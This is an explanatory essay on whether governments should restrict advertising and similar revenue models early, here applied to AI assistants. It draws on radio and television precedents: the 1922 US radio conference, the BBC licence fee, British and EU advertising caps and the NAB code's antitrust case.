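# Restricting a technology's revenue model before the industry depends on it: precedents and lessons for AI assistants

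## What is a restriction on a revenue model, and why might timing matter?

A revenue model is how a service earns money, including who pays, what they pay for, and how the price is calculated. A commercial radio station charges advertisers for airtime, a newspaper may charge its readers by the month, and a financial adviser may take a commission from the company whose fund the client buys. Governments have sometimes restricted such arrangements by capping the minutes of advertising on television, restricting advertising aimed at children, letting households refuse sales calls, and forbidding brokers and financial advisers to take money from firms that want their clients' business. They adopted some of these rules while the practice was new and others after firms had come to depend on the revenue.

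Governments now face the same choice over AI assistants, conversational systems that answer questions or carry out tasks. OpenAI launched advertising in its assistant, ChatGPT, in February 2026. By 31 August, the company was reporting annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months). *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites this figure and presents an economic model of how such platforms combine advertisements with subscriptions.

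"Revenue model" is a narrower term than "business model", which has no settled meaning. *The Business Model* (Zott, Amit and Massa, 2011) reviewed 103 publications on business models and found that 37% did not define the term. A business model usually includes both the value a firm creates for its customers and the part of that value it captures as income, while a revenue model covers only the income.

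Restricting how a firm earns is therefore different from restricting what it sells. A broadcaster that may not sell airtime to advertisers can still make the same programmes if somebody else pays for them, whereas a rule against indecent programmes applies whoever pays. The two kinds of restriction can overlap. An advertisement is part of what the listener hears, and in an AI assistant a sponsor might influence which product the answer recommends. A rule against designs that keep people talking for longer formally restricts the product, but it also cuts the income of any service that sells advertisements by the view.

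### Six instruments

| Instrument | What the rule does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Forbids the practice altogether | A public broadcaster may carry no advertising |
| Volume cap | Limits how much of the practice is allowed | A television channel may show at most 12 minutes of advertising an hour |
| Audience exclusion | Forbids the practice towards one group | A chatbot may not show advertisements to minors |
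| Consent rule | Lets people refuse (opt-out), or requires their agreement first (opt-in) | Telemarketers may not ring a household on a do-not-call list |
| Payment ban | Forbids someone who serves a client to take money from a third party that wants the client's business | A financial adviser may not accept commission from a fund company |
| Disclosure rule | Allows a payment or advertisement if the firm tells the user about it | A stockbroker must publish what trading firms pay it for customers' orders |

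The chatbot example is a current proposal. Ji and colleagues report that Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to that effect, the Youth AI Privacy Act, in the US Congress in 2026.

These instruments differ widely in how much revenue they remove. A volume cap keeps the revenue model going on a smaller scale and may raise the price of the remaining advertising minutes. An audience exclusion removes little revenue if the group is small, but the firm has to know who belongs to it. The effect of a consent rule depends heavily on the default, since many people never change a setting. An opt-out rule preserves most of the practice, while an opt-in rule may end most of it. A payment ban shifts the charge to the client, who must then pay openly for what had looked free. Disclosure removes revenue only if users who learn of the payment go elsewhere.

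### Measuring dependence

Whether a restriction comes early or late could mean several things: the age of the technology, the number of its users, the years since the first firm tried the practice. For a rule about money the most direct measure is how much of the industry's money is at stake. Dependence is the share of the covered firms' total revenue that comes from the practice the rule would restrict:

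dependence = revenue from the restricted practice ÷ total revenue of the covered firms

A service that earns $8 million of its $100 million annual revenue from advertising has a dependence on advertising of 8%. A restriction is early if the government adopts it when dependence is under about 10%, intermediate between 10% and 50%, and late above 50%. These cut-offs are a convention. The theory of regulation provides no basis for treating 11% as different in kind from 9%, and the figures for many historical industries are too rough to distinguish the two.

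The measure has two weaknesses. First, an average can hide a firm that gets most of its revenue from the practice. If ten firms each have revenue of $100 million, and only one carries advertising, which brings in $80 million, the industry's dependence is 8%. A ban would count as early, but that one firm would lose four-fifths of its revenue and would probably fight hard against it. Second, the measure counts only present revenue. A company that gets 8% of its revenue from advertising this year may have raised capital by promising that the share will reach 60% in five years, so its investors already have a reason to oppose a ban.

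### Why delay might make a restriction harder

Three older bodies of theory bear on timing. None of them was about revenue models, so each needs some adapting.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them, or see them coming, while they can still change the technology. These conditions seldom occur together. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. By the time such harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

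Changing a technology becomes more expensive as other things are built around it, because they have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost, as Genus and Stirling (2018) note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A revenue model might become entrenched in the same way. Once advertising pays for a free service, the company hires a sales force, signs contracts with advertisers and builds capacity for users who pay nothing. A ban on advertising then threatens all of these as well as the advertisements.

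Politics may add to the control cost. Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, even when they agree on what they want. Suppose that a practice costs each of ten million users $10 a year and that five firms share the proceeds equally. Each firm has $20 million a year at stake. A user who campaigns against the practice can recover at most $10 a year, and will get the same amount if other people campaign instead. So the firms organise and the users don't, although both groups have the same total at stake. Olson noted that most American industries contained few enough firms to organise voluntarily, whereas consumers had no comparable organisation. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

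By itself, this argument is about who lobbies, not when. The five firms outmatch the ten million users in the first year as well as the twentieth. The argument supports a conclusion about timing only if we also assume that the firms' stake grows with dependence and that they will spend more to defend a larger stake. That is plausible, but firms also lobby for money they have not yet earned. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, a study of how governments should handle changes in the law, points out that if concentrated losses lead to organised lobbying, concentrated gains should too. Olson also limited the claim. He argued that an industry has disproportionate power over questions that matter mainly to itself, but often loses on questions that divide the whole country, where it faces unions and other large organisations. Whether early rules meet weaker lobbying is an empirical question.

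The economist Gordon Tullock offered a reason why people would fiercely resist ending a practice even when it no longer makes anybody rich. Many government programmes meant to help an industry seem after a while to give it no benefit. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) argues that the gains went to those who were there at the start, while later entrants paid a price to enter that already reflected the advantage. Ending the programme would still bring "large losses for the entrenched interests".

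Law & Liberty's *The Transitional Gains Trap*, a short commentary on the article, illustrates the mechanism with taxi licences. Suppose a city limits the number of cabs, and each licence brings in an extra $10,000 a year as a result. If investors want a 5% return, the licence will sell for about $10,000 ÷ 0.05 = $200,000. The first holder, who got it free, is $200,000 better off. The second holder pays $200,000 and makes only the ordinary 5%. If the city then lifts the limit, the second holder loses the whole $200,000 without ever having made an unusual profit. People who bought nothing can be hurt in the same way. Tullock (1986), *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, gives the example of a state university whose degree loses its scarcity value as more people take it. Closing the university would still hurt the students then enrolled.

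Tullock was writing about privileges that a government grants, and a company selling advertisements in an open market holds no such privilege. But his point about the pricing of expected income still applies. Somebody who buys shares in an advertising-funded service pays for its expected advertising revenue, so they may earn no more than a normal return and would lose heavily from a ban. The government could in principle compensate them, but *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption* (Munger, 2018) explains that this rarely happens because it is very difficult to promise compensation in a way the holders will believe. According to Law & Liberty's summary, Tullock advised avoiding such traps in the first place.

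A late ban on advertising may also be harder on firms for purely commercial reasons. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) simulates markets in which AI services answer queries under different advertising policies. Heavy advertising brought in more money at first, but it drove users away and slowed subscription growth. A service that later went ad-free did not catch up with one that had been ad-free throughout. If real markets behave like the simulated ones, firms facing a late ban would have less subscription income to replace their advertising revenue than they might have had.

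The case for restricting a revenue model early has to rest on the difficulty of passing and enforcing a late rule. The popular argument that a late restriction is unfair to firms that relied on the old law deserves less weight than it usually gets. Kaplow regards it as circular. Firms know that laws change often, so investors can weigh the risk of a new rule much as they weigh the risk of a new competitor. A government that acts late can also reduce the harm to these firms by phasing the rule in, exempting existing investments or paying compensation.

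### The case against acting early

Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason for caution about acting early. A government that acts while dependence is at 5% has, almost by definition, seen little of the practice, so it may forbid something harmless or miss the harmful part. Early evidence also tends to concern what people expect to do. In a survey cited by Ji and colleagues, 27% of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said they would become less willing to use personalisation if advertising were introduced. That is a reason for concern, but it is far from a measurement of actual harm.

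Croy objects that this kind of ignorance is a matter of degree. Nobody in 1908 could predict the effects of the motor car, but a forecaster in 1990 could say a good deal about those of the electric car, because so much of it was familiar. Advertising in an AI assistant looks more like the electric car. It is an old practice in a new setting, so precedents from broadcasting or finance may be useful.

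The other objection concerns money. A restriction may remove the funds that make a service widely available, and Ji and colleagues show how this could come about. In their model a single platform offers several plans, each with its own quality of response, amount of advertising and price. Consumers differ in how much they value quality, and the platform cannot tell who is who. If subscriptions are the only source of income, improving the cheapest plan is risky, because people who would have paid for the premium plan may trade down. The platform therefore offers nothing useful to consumers below a certain valuation. With θ for a consumer's valuation, F(θ) for the share of consumers at or below it and f(θ) for the density at that point, the threshold lies where

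θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ) = 0

If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left-hand side becomes 2θ − 1 and the threshold is one half, so half of all consumers would get no useful service. Advertising revenue can make it worthwhile to serve some of them.

Other users are worse off as a result. Mid-tier plans get worse, which makes them a less attractive alternative for premium subscribers, so the platform can charge more for an ad-free service that has not improved. In some settings, consumers as a whole do better under a moderate cap than with either unlimited advertising or none. The model assumes a monopoly and that better answers make advertisements more valuable, an effect no study has yet measured directly. A ban also does not always leave people with nothing. At its February launch, for example, OpenAI let free users avoid advertisements by accepting fewer messages a day. Taken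 at face value, the result is evidence against outright bans at any date and gives little reason to avoid an early cap.

Collingridge's answer to uncertainty was to prefer decisions that are quick and easy to reverse. An early restriction can become hard to reverse, even if few firms rely on the forbidden revenue when it is adopted, because other firms benefit from it. A rule that keeps advertising out of one medium protects the income of rival media, which would lose by repeal and so have reason to oppose it. The restriction is then subject to Tullock's trap. An expiry date or a compulsory review would help, but would also give the industry a fixed occasion to lobby.

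### Four tests of whether a rule worked

People who call a restriction a success may mean quite different things by it. Four tests keep them apart.

1. A government adopted the rule, and the rule survived. Repeal counts against it, and so do exemptions that leave only the name.
2. The restricted practice fell. There were fewer advertising minutes, sales calls or commissions than there would otherwise have been.
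3. The harm that the rule was meant to reduce fell: children's exposure to sales messages, say, or bad financial advice.
4. The money did not move to an equivalent practice. Replacing a restricted practice with another that has the same economic effect is circumvention.

Early rules are hard to judge by the second test, because a practice that has hardly begun can't decline much. Judging them requires a comparison with a similar country or medium that had no such rule. The first test is biased because proposals that lobbyists killed in committee leave fewer traces than laws do, so a collection of adopted rules will make restriction look easier than it was.

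The fourth test takes the most judgement. For example, a government might ban commissions that pay financial advisers $50 million a year, and fund companies might then start paying the same advisers $45 million a year for "marketing support". Commissions would have dropped to zero, but clients would still be getting advice from people the sellers pay.

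## Why did early attempts to keep advertising off radio fail in America and succeed in Britain?

In the early 1920s, officials in both the United States and Britain wanted to keep advertising off the radio. Hardly any station in either country earned money from advertising yet, so both governments were considering the question before the industry depended on that revenue. By 1934, American broadcasting got almost all its revenue from advertising, while the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) carried practically none.

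### The American recommendation of 1922

More than 500 stations were broadcasting in the United States by the end of 1922. White's *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)* explains that most of them sold no airtime. Their owners ran them to publicise something else, such as a shop, a newspaper or a make of radio set, and singers performed for free. One exception was Frank Bremer, an amateur in Jersey City who reportedly leased his station to a newspaper in 1920, charging $35 for twice-weekly broadcasts.

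Few people expected this generosity to last. Proposed replacements included coin-operated receivers and a levy on radio equipment manufacturers. In February 1922 the telephone company AT&T announced a plan it called toll broadcasting, in which it would build stations and sell time on them to businesses that wanted to address the public.

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, ran the department that licensed stations. He called a conference in Washington that same month and told it that so great a possibility for service must not "be drowned in advertising chatter", a speech quoted in his memoir *Radio Gets A Policeman* (republished in 2025). The final text, Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922), recommended a complete ban on direct advertising. Indirect advertising could give only the station's call letters and the name of the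 firm behind the broadcast. The members cited a shortage of wavelengths. They had struggled to fit in the services people already wanted, and they expected advertising to take up a great many channels.

The recommendation would have restricted what advertisers could say, but still allowed stations to sell airtime. The conference wanted toll broadcasting to "develop naturally under close observation", although with the lowest priority for licences. A company could have paid for an hour of music and had the announcer read out its name, but it could not have described its goods or quoted a price.

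### Who could have made the ban binding?

Congress could have kept advertising off radio by statute, but Hoover could not do it alone. The Radio Act of 1912 dealt mainly with ships. It let his department license operators and regulate wavelengths, but gave it no clear power over how stations earned money. The conference asked Congress to give the Secretary "adequate legal authority" over stations. Congress took five years to pass a new law, and the department never adopted the advertising recommendation as official policy.

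AT&T went ahead and opened a New York station in July 1922, then moved the broadcasts to another station, WEAF, in August because of technical problems. On 28 August the Queensboro Corporation paid for a fifteen-minute talk on WEAF promoting its apartments. This was the kind of direct advertising that the conference had wanted to prohibit four months earlier.

Smaller stations were more nervous about selling airtime. WGI, near Boston, began doing so in April 1922 at $1 a minute and stopped almost immediately. White gives two explanations, that the local radio inspector intervened and that AT&T enforced its patents. A station in Newark quietly took cash from advertisers WEAF did not want, but worried that federal regulators would shut it down.

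AT&T claimed that all but 41 of the country's stations infringed its patents, so it might have been able to ban advertising as a condition of its patent licences. Instead, it settled a test lawsuit in 1924 on terms that let any station sell airtime if it paid the licence fee.

The later radio conferences retreated from the position of 1922. The 1923 report did not mention toll broadcasting. In 1924 Hoover warned that there would be no radio left if a President's speech became "the meat in the sandwich of two patent medicine advertisements", but he added that listeners would decide and that he knew of no practical way to make them pay. The Fourth National Radio Conference's *Proceedings and Recommendations for Regulation of Radio* lists a committee on advertising and publicity at the 1925 conference, but that conference also left the matter to the industry.

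Hoover says the law was delayed because he wanted more experience before drafting one, Congress was busy, and its members told him that the voluntary system was working. He also opposed government broadcasting, because he thought free speech was safer in private hands, and he accepted that this left advertising as "the only method of support". Having ruled out public money, he could ask advertisers for restraint but could hardly forbid them to advertise. Collingridge's dilemma fits this history badly, because people foresaw the harm in 1922, when advertising would have been easy to stop, but they lacked a law and another way to pay for the programmes.

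Interference between stations forced Congress to act. A Chicago station took a wavelength the department had not assigned it, and won in court in 1926. About 200 new stations then came on the air, and few respected one another's frequencies. McChesney (1991), in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*, describes the Radio Act of February 1927 as emergency legislation that Congress rushed through with little debate. The Act created a Federal Radio Commission to license stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". It required stations to announce who had paid for a programme but set no limit on advertising.

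### The fight over reserved channels

Non-profit stations, most of them linked to colleges, made up about two-fifths of American stations in 1925. In 1928 the Commission gave almost every station a new frequency and power level. It favoured commercial stations, arguing that the search for profit would lead them to broadcast what the public wanted, and called educational and religious broadcasters "propaganda" stations. When two applicants wanted the same frequency, it usually made them share it and gave most of the hours to the one it thought more worthy. The other often struggled to stay on the air. McChesney reports that non-profit stations had 2% of broadcasting time by 1934. Radio advertising, which had barely existed nationally before 1928, brought in $72 million in 1934.

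In January 1932 the Senate asked the Federal Radio Commission how it might reduce or even eliminate radio advertising. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1932) printed the answers. Stations and networks had taken in $77.8 million in 1931, and selling airtime was the industry's only source of income. Sponsored programmes filled 36% of the hours, and the sales talk within them filled 6.55%. The Commission wrote that any plan to eliminate advertising would "destroy the present system of broadcasting".

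The Commission also considered letting stations announce only a sponsor's name, which was close to what the 1922 conference had recommended, but thought this impracticable. Such a rule would have cost stations almost nothing in 1922, but advertising agencies now predicted that it would drive away 75% to 90% of commercial accounts. The agencies had reason to exaggerate, but even a much smaller loss would have been serious, since 180 stations had lost money in 1931.

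Reformers in Congress mostly sought less than a ban on radio advertising. Senator Simeon Fess proposed reserving 15% of channels for non-profit use. In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed 25% in an amendment to the bill that became the Communications Act. The idea for the amendment came from Father John Harney of the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order. The order's New York station shared a frequency with a commercial station and had about 15 hours a week, while the commercial station had about 110.

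The amendment would have cancelled every existing licence within 90 days, which Wagner later extended to six months (Congressional Record, 1934). It also allowed the non-profit stations to sell enough time to support themselves, so it would have moved advertising revenue to them without necessarily reducing the amount of advertising. If revenue had moved in proportion to the channels, they would have received about $18 million of the $72 million a year.

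Heinl Radio Business Letter (1934), an industry newsletter, reported that the National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, had sounded "a general alarm". The association told a House committee that hearings for all the existing licensees would take at least two years, and that stations would lose business as soon as advertisers heard the news. It also argued that reserved channels would give free speech only to the churches and groups lucky or rich enough to get one. It rushed copies of this statement to broadcasters across the country. In April its bulletin, NAB Reports (1934), had criticised the bill for legislating before the new commission could investigate. The reformers had support from Catholic organisations, which sent petitions from all over the country, and from the National Education Association, which backed reserved channels.

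In the Senate debate on 15 May, Wagner said that commercial stations had captured 98% of broadcasting. Senator Clarence Dill, who was managing the bill, replied that a large station cost $100,000 to $200,000 to build and about as much each year to run. He argued that non-profit stations would have to sell 60% to 75% of their valuable airtime to cover this, and would in practice become commercial stations. Harney had told the House committee that his station cost about $40,000 a year and earned less than $300 from advertising. He blamed the low advertising income on the station's short hours.

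The Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23. Fess voted against it, although he had complained that afternoon about "the pollution of the air for commercial purposes". Congress instead told the new Federal Communications Commission to study the idea. Hearings opened in October, according to NAB Reports, and the following January the Commission advised against reserving channels.

It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered. The broadcasters campaigned hard, but the amendment also had weaknesses of its own. It would have disrupted every licence in the country at once, and it offered non-profit stations channels without the money to use them.

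### What Britain did differently

The British Post Office already had the powers Hoover lacked. Under the Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904, anyone sending or receiving radio signals needed a Post Office licence. In 1922 the Post Office persuaded the main manufacturers of radio sets to form a single broadcaster, the British Broadcasting Company, partly to avoid the crowded wavelengths of America. The company could not take payment for broadcasts without the Postmaster General's consent. Its money came mainly from half of the ten-shilling fee (a little over $2) for each receiving licence and a royalty on the sets its members sold.

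This arrangement soon ran into trouble, because many listeners built their own sets and paid neither the royalty nor the fee. In 1923 the government appointed a committee under Sir Frederick Sykes to review it. The committee rejected advertising because its members feared that a few big advertisers would buy up the airtime and that programme standards would fall. They recommended giving the company a larger share of the licence fee and ending the royalty.

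A second committee, under the Earl of Crawford, recommended in 1926 that a public corporation replace the manufacturers' company and keep the licence fee. The British Broadcasting Corporation took over on 1 January 1927. By then, more than two million people held receiving licences.

### Testing the explanations

Timing alone cannot explain the difference, because the American conference made its recommendation before AT&T had sold any airtime and before the British company existed. Timing did help Britain keep its ban. When the Crawford committee met, no British broadcaster had advertising income to defend, and newspapers that feared losing advertisers to radio had a reason to support the ban.

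Whether broadcasters had another source of money explains more of the difference. Three American companies faced something like an advertising ban without such a source. AT&T used its patent agreements to stop General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) from selling airtime. As their programmes became more ambitious, they lost more money. In 1925 they set up a committee to study whether they could continue without advertising, and it concluded that "there is no way". In 1926 they created the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), a network that sold time to advertisers.

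Evidence from other countries supports this. The Radio Commission's survey of foreign systems, summarised in Broadcasters' News Bulletin (1932), found that systems funded entirely by licence fees or subsidies generally refused advertising, while private stations relied mainly on it for income. This is only a correlation, since a government that disliked advertising might both ban it and choose to fund radio through fees.

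Many Americans probably gave up too easily on collecting money from listeners, which they thought was impractical. In 1925 *Radio Broadcast* magazine gave a $500 prize to H. D. Kellogg, who proposed an annual tax of $2 on each vacuum tube in a receiver and 50 cents on each crystal. British listeners were already paying a comparable sum, and although many evaded the fee, it supported a national service. The harder problem in America would have been dividing the money among more than 500 privately owned stations.

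Britain avoided that problem by licensing only one broadcaster, which also made the ban easy to enforce. But a monopoly does not rule out advertising. AT&T believed its patents gave it a near-monopoly of American broadcasting, and it planned to fill its stations with paid programmes.

Manufacturers' interests explain less of the difference, because they were much the same in both countries at first. Manufacturers broadcast to sell receivers, and some feared that advertising would put buyers off. This fear made it easier for British manufacturers to accept the ban, while American manufacturers became less reluctant to advertise on air as programmes became more expensive.

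Two countries are too few to measure these causes separately, but Britain most likely succeeded because the Post Office could enforce a ban and the licence fee replaced advertising revenue. Acting early kept the opposition small, but it could not provide the enforcement power or the funding.

### What the British model cost

Listeners got a national service without advertising, and producers could make programmes that no advertiser would have paid for. In return, everyone with a set had to pay the same fee, rich or poor, whether or not they liked the programmes. They also had only one broadcaster, which under its first head, John Reith, filled Sundays largely with religion and serious music.

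Hoover's worry about free speech had some basis. During the General Strike of 1926, the BBC gave in to government pressure and kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air. Until 1928 the government also barred it from broadcasting on controversial subjects. But private control also restricted what was broadcast. Harney told the House committee that a priest who spoke on a network's *Catholic Hour* felt unable to discuss certain subjects on it. And around 1928 George Washington Hill, the tobacco executive who was NBC's biggest advertiser, made the network's president join weekly dances in its boardroom to test the music Hill was sponsoring.

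The British model would also have been expensive in a country as large as the United States. The Radio Commission estimated that a government system with three national programmes would cost $120 million to build and $100 million a year to maintain, not counting performers' pay. The maintenance cost alone exceeded the industry's revenue in 1931.

### Dependence and the four tests

| Decision | Dependence on advertising | Result |
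|---|---|---|
| US radio conference, 1922 | Close to zero (early) | Recommended a ban on direct advertising; nobody made it binding |
| Sykes committee, 1923 | Close to zero (early) | Rejected advertising in favour of the licence fee |
| Crawford committee, 1926 | Close to zero (early) | Kept the licence fee under a public corporation |
| US Radio Act, 1927 | Uncertain | Set no limit on advertising |
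| US Radio Commission report, 1932 | Close to 100% (late) | Advised against strict limits |
| Wagner-Hatfield amendment, 1934 | Close to 100% (late) | Failed in the Senate, 42 to 23 |

Advertising's share of American stations' income in 1922 was close to zero if owners' subsidies are counted as income. Counting them makes more sense because most stations had no revenue at all, and one whose only income was a $35 lease would otherwise appear 100% dependent on advertising. The share in 1927 depends on which firms one includes. Advertising may have provided much of what stations themselves earned, but it was small compared with the other income of the manufacturers that owned some of the largest stations.

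The United States fails the test of adoption and survival because no ban on radio advertising ever took effect, and broadcasters had no binding rule to circumvent. Advertising grew, and so did the sales talk that Hoover had complained about.

Britain restricted radio advertising, and the restriction has lasted at the BBC. Its licence-funded services still carry no advertising, although rival commercial television began in 1955 and commercial radio in 1973. Apart from a few sponsored concerts in the 1920s, the BBC broadcast almost nothing that advertisers had paid for, while sponsors were filling over a third of American radio hours. British listeners also avoided most of the sales talk, though whether they got better programmes is largely a matter of taste.

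The British ban did worst at preventing circumvention. The BBC sold advertisements in its magazine, the *Radio Times*, from 1923. In the 1930s Radio Normandy and Radio Luxembourg began broadcasting commercial programmes in English from the Continent, and attracted large audiences in Britain, especially on Sundays. British companies bought airtime on these stations because they could not buy it at home.

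## Did limits on the amount of broadcast advertising last?

British television carried no advertising until 1955. When Parliament decided to allow advertising, it also limited the amount, before any company had sold airtime. That limit lasted for more than half a century with small changes. American regulators first proposed a binding limit in 1963, after commercial stations had depended on advertising for decades, and the proposal never took effect.

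### Britain's six minutes an hour

The UK Parliament's *Television Act 1954* set up the Independent Television Authority to supervise private companies that would make programmes and earn their money from advertisers. The Act forbade sponsorship, in a clause reprinted in *British Television Advertising* (Henry, 1986). A soap company could buy a minute of airtime, but it could not pay for a play and choose the author. Advertisements could appear only at the beginning or end of a programme or in "natural breaks" within it. They could not appear during a religious service or immediately before or after one, as a minister reminded the Commons (Hansard, 1955).

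The Act limited advertising time only vaguely, requiring that it not be "so great as to detract from the value of the programmes". In the debate in Hansard's *Second Schedule*, the Labour member C. R. Hobson proposed a cap of 5%, or three minutes an hour. His seconder predicted that without a number the Authority would leave the decision to the programme companies, who would leave it to the advertising agents. David Gammans, the minister in charge, refused to fix a figure "without the scheme having been put into operation". He thought that viewers would switch off if there was too much advertising, and that the Authority would probably settle on about six minutes.

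The limit lasted. Hansard records the Authority's decision to allow six minutes of advertising an hour, in no more than six separate periods. As the regulator, the Authority could change the limit without a new law, which suited a government that had never seen commercial television in practice.

In the same debate, Ness Edwards, a former Postmaster General, predicted that the companies would crowd their advertisements into the hours between 8 and 10 p.m., when most people were watching, and commission plays with convenient pauses. Another member, Christopher Mayhew, said that an American broadcaster had added such pauses to a play of his to sell cigarettes. An hourly limit dealt with the crowding but did little about contrived pauses. However, the Postmaster General made the final decision on the interval between breaks.

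The six-minute limit also exempted shoppers' guides and advertising documentaries, some of which Gammans expected to last half an hour. He argued that viewers would want them and that a documentary would have to be interesting in itself. Edwards called these programmes "all advertising". The government ended the shoppers' guides in 1963.

Otherwise the rules changed little. Ofcom, the current British regulator, wrote in 2008 that they had "evolved only slowly" since the mid-1950s. Ofcom's *Code on the Scheduling of Television* limited advertising on the main public service channels, which include the successors of the 1955 companies, to an average of seven minutes an hour over the day and eight between 6 and 11 p.m.

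The cap restricted the companies' income much less than the number of minutes they could sell, so they had less reason to fight it than its strictness suggests. For decades each company was normally the only seller of television advertising in its region, and advertisers who wanted the scarce minutes had to pay its price.

### The American code and the plan to make it binding

The American television industry also limited advertising, under rules it wrote itself. From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters ran a television code that any station could subscribe to. By the time it ended, the code allowed network affiliates 9½ minutes of commercials an hour in the peak evening period and 16 minutes at other times, according to the federal judge's opinion in the antitrust case *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene 1982). A station that broke the rules could lose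 the right to display the association's "Seal of Good Practice". In 1978 more than 65% of commercial stations subscribed, and they accounted for about 85% of viewing.

A separate radio code allowed 18 minutes of advertising an hour, but many stations went over that limit. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1963) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had checked the logs of 134 stations applying to renew their licences. The FCC found that 40% had exceeded 18 minutes in at least one hour, and some had run between 21 and 26 minutes.

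In May 1963 the FCC voted 4 to 3 to propose making the codes' time limits binding on every station. Its legal position was stronger than Hoover's had been in 1922, because it licensed stations in the "public interest". The chairman, William Henry, told a House subcommittee in November that even the commissioners who disliked the plan thought the FCC had the power to adopt it. He said the FCC already considered excessive advertising when it renewed licences, but judged it by an unwritten standard that it had steadily relaxed.

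By then, commercial stations depended on advertising for almost all their income. Thirty broadcasters and four congressmen testified against the FCC (Broadcasting, 1963). Only the Commission and one member of the subcommittee, John Moss of California, favoured its plan. The broadcasters' association had organised much of this opposition from behind the scenes, and many witnesses had coordinated their statements with it (*Assault and battery on Capitol Hill*, Broadcasting, 1963).

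Some of their arguments were about money. Jack Harris, who managed stations in Houston, testified that the limits could "eventually strangle the broadcast industry" (Broadcasting, 1963). He also made fun of the FCC's 2,500 complaints from the public, which came to one for every 270,000 receivers. Few people write to a regulator about anything, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that listeners were content.

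The financial argument is odd, because most television stations had already accepted the limits the FCC was proposing. The rule would have cost little at first for a station that kept to the code. But the station would have lost the freedom to leave the code, or to vote for looser limits later, and it might have lost its licence instead of a seal if it broke the rule. LeRoy Collins, the association's president, warned that if a station could not make money under the government's plan, the FCC would next want to inspect its books.

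Representative Walter Rogers of Texas, who chaired the subcommittee, wrote a bill forbidding the FCC to limit the amount of broadcast advertising. The House passed it in February 1964 by 317 votes to 43. Several opponents of the bill said they feared that broadcasters would retaliate at the next election, according to Broadcasting (1964). Their fear was reasonable, because candidates were already buying airtime for that year's primaries. Another issue of Broadcasting (1964) called Rogers the industry's "congressional hero" and announced that he would receive an honour at a banquet during the broadcasters' convention.

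The bill never became law, and the magazine had thought its chances in the Senate doubtful. The House vote doesn't fully explain the plan's defeat, because the FCC had already abandoned the rule in January. By then, one of the four commissioners who had voted for it had left and others were having second thoughts. The FCC went back to dealing with excessive advertising case by case. Still, the size of the House majority must have discouraged any commissioner who hoped to try again.

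### How antitrust law ended the voluntary limits

The code then lasted until another part of the government, the Department of Justice, sued the association in June 1979 under the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. The department argued that by agreeing to sell fewer minutes of advertising, the stations were keeping the price of each minute high. According to the complaint, commercial stations had earned more than $3.6 billion from selling airtime in 1977.

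In March 1982 the judge, Harold Greene, struck down without a trial a rule against advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than sixty seconds. Under the rule, a small firm that wanted to mention a second product had to buy a full minute instead of half a minute, which could add more than $100,000 on a popular network programme. Greene left the limits on minutes of advertising for trial because he could not tell from the written evidence whether they affected prices. The price of television advertising also depends on the audience, the programme and the time of day, and stations might not have sold more time even without the code.

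The association settled instead of going to trial. Greene (1982), *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, approved a decree in November that barred the association for ten years from setting or even suggesting limits on advertising time. Each station could still set its own limit, and the association could still lobby for a law. Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, asked Greene to keep the limits for children's programmes. He sympathised but replied that only Congress could exempt an industry from antitrust law.

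If the government was right that the broadcasters' voluntary cap on advertising time raised prices, that helps explain why they defended it but fought the same cap from the FCC. They could also relax their own cap when it no longer suited them. But no court ever decided whether the time limits had raised prices.

The FCC removed its own guidelines on advertising time for radio in 1981 and for television in 1984. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that no limits remained even in children's programmes, where Congress was then trying to restore them.

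Advertising appears to have increased afterwards, though the evidence is thin. Dempsey's *The American System*, a history written in the early 2000s, reports that advertising in peak-time television had grown by more than 16% in seven years. Some radio stations carried up to 22 minutes of advertising an hour, and some used a computer system that cut pauses from talk programmes to fit in up to five more minutes.

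The television figure suggests growth but covers a period long after the limits ended, so other causes may explain it. The radio figure is even less conclusive, because some stations had already run 21 minutes or more in 1963, under a code that allowed 18. Greene had doubted that the end of the code would bring a large increase in commercials. He noted that there was no evidence that every subscribing station had used all the time the code allowed, and he expected competition for viewers to restrain stations.

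### Europe keeps the percentage and changes the period

The European Union's *Directive 89/552/EEC* (the Television without Frontiers Directive, 1989) let a channel that followed its home country's rules broadcast to other member countries. This made common minimum standards necessary. Advertisements had to be easy to recognise and kept separate from programmes, and spot advertisements could fill no more than 20% of an hour (12 minutes). National regulators could set stricter rules but not looser ones, as Ofcom explained when it reviewed the British limits.

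This cap falls between the British and American cases because some European countries were only beginning to license private channels in 1989, while others already had large ones that depended on advertising. The limit was also generous, at twice the original British allowance.

In 2018 the EU kept its 20% limit on advertising time but applied it over longer periods. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a public body that tracks media law, summarises the new rule as 20% of the time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and 20% of the time between 6 p.m. and midnight.

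Consider the hour from 8 to 9 p.m. on a channel that sells all the advertising it can. Under the old rule it could show 12 minutes in that hour, and 12 in each of the other five hours of the evening:

6 × 12 = 72 minutes

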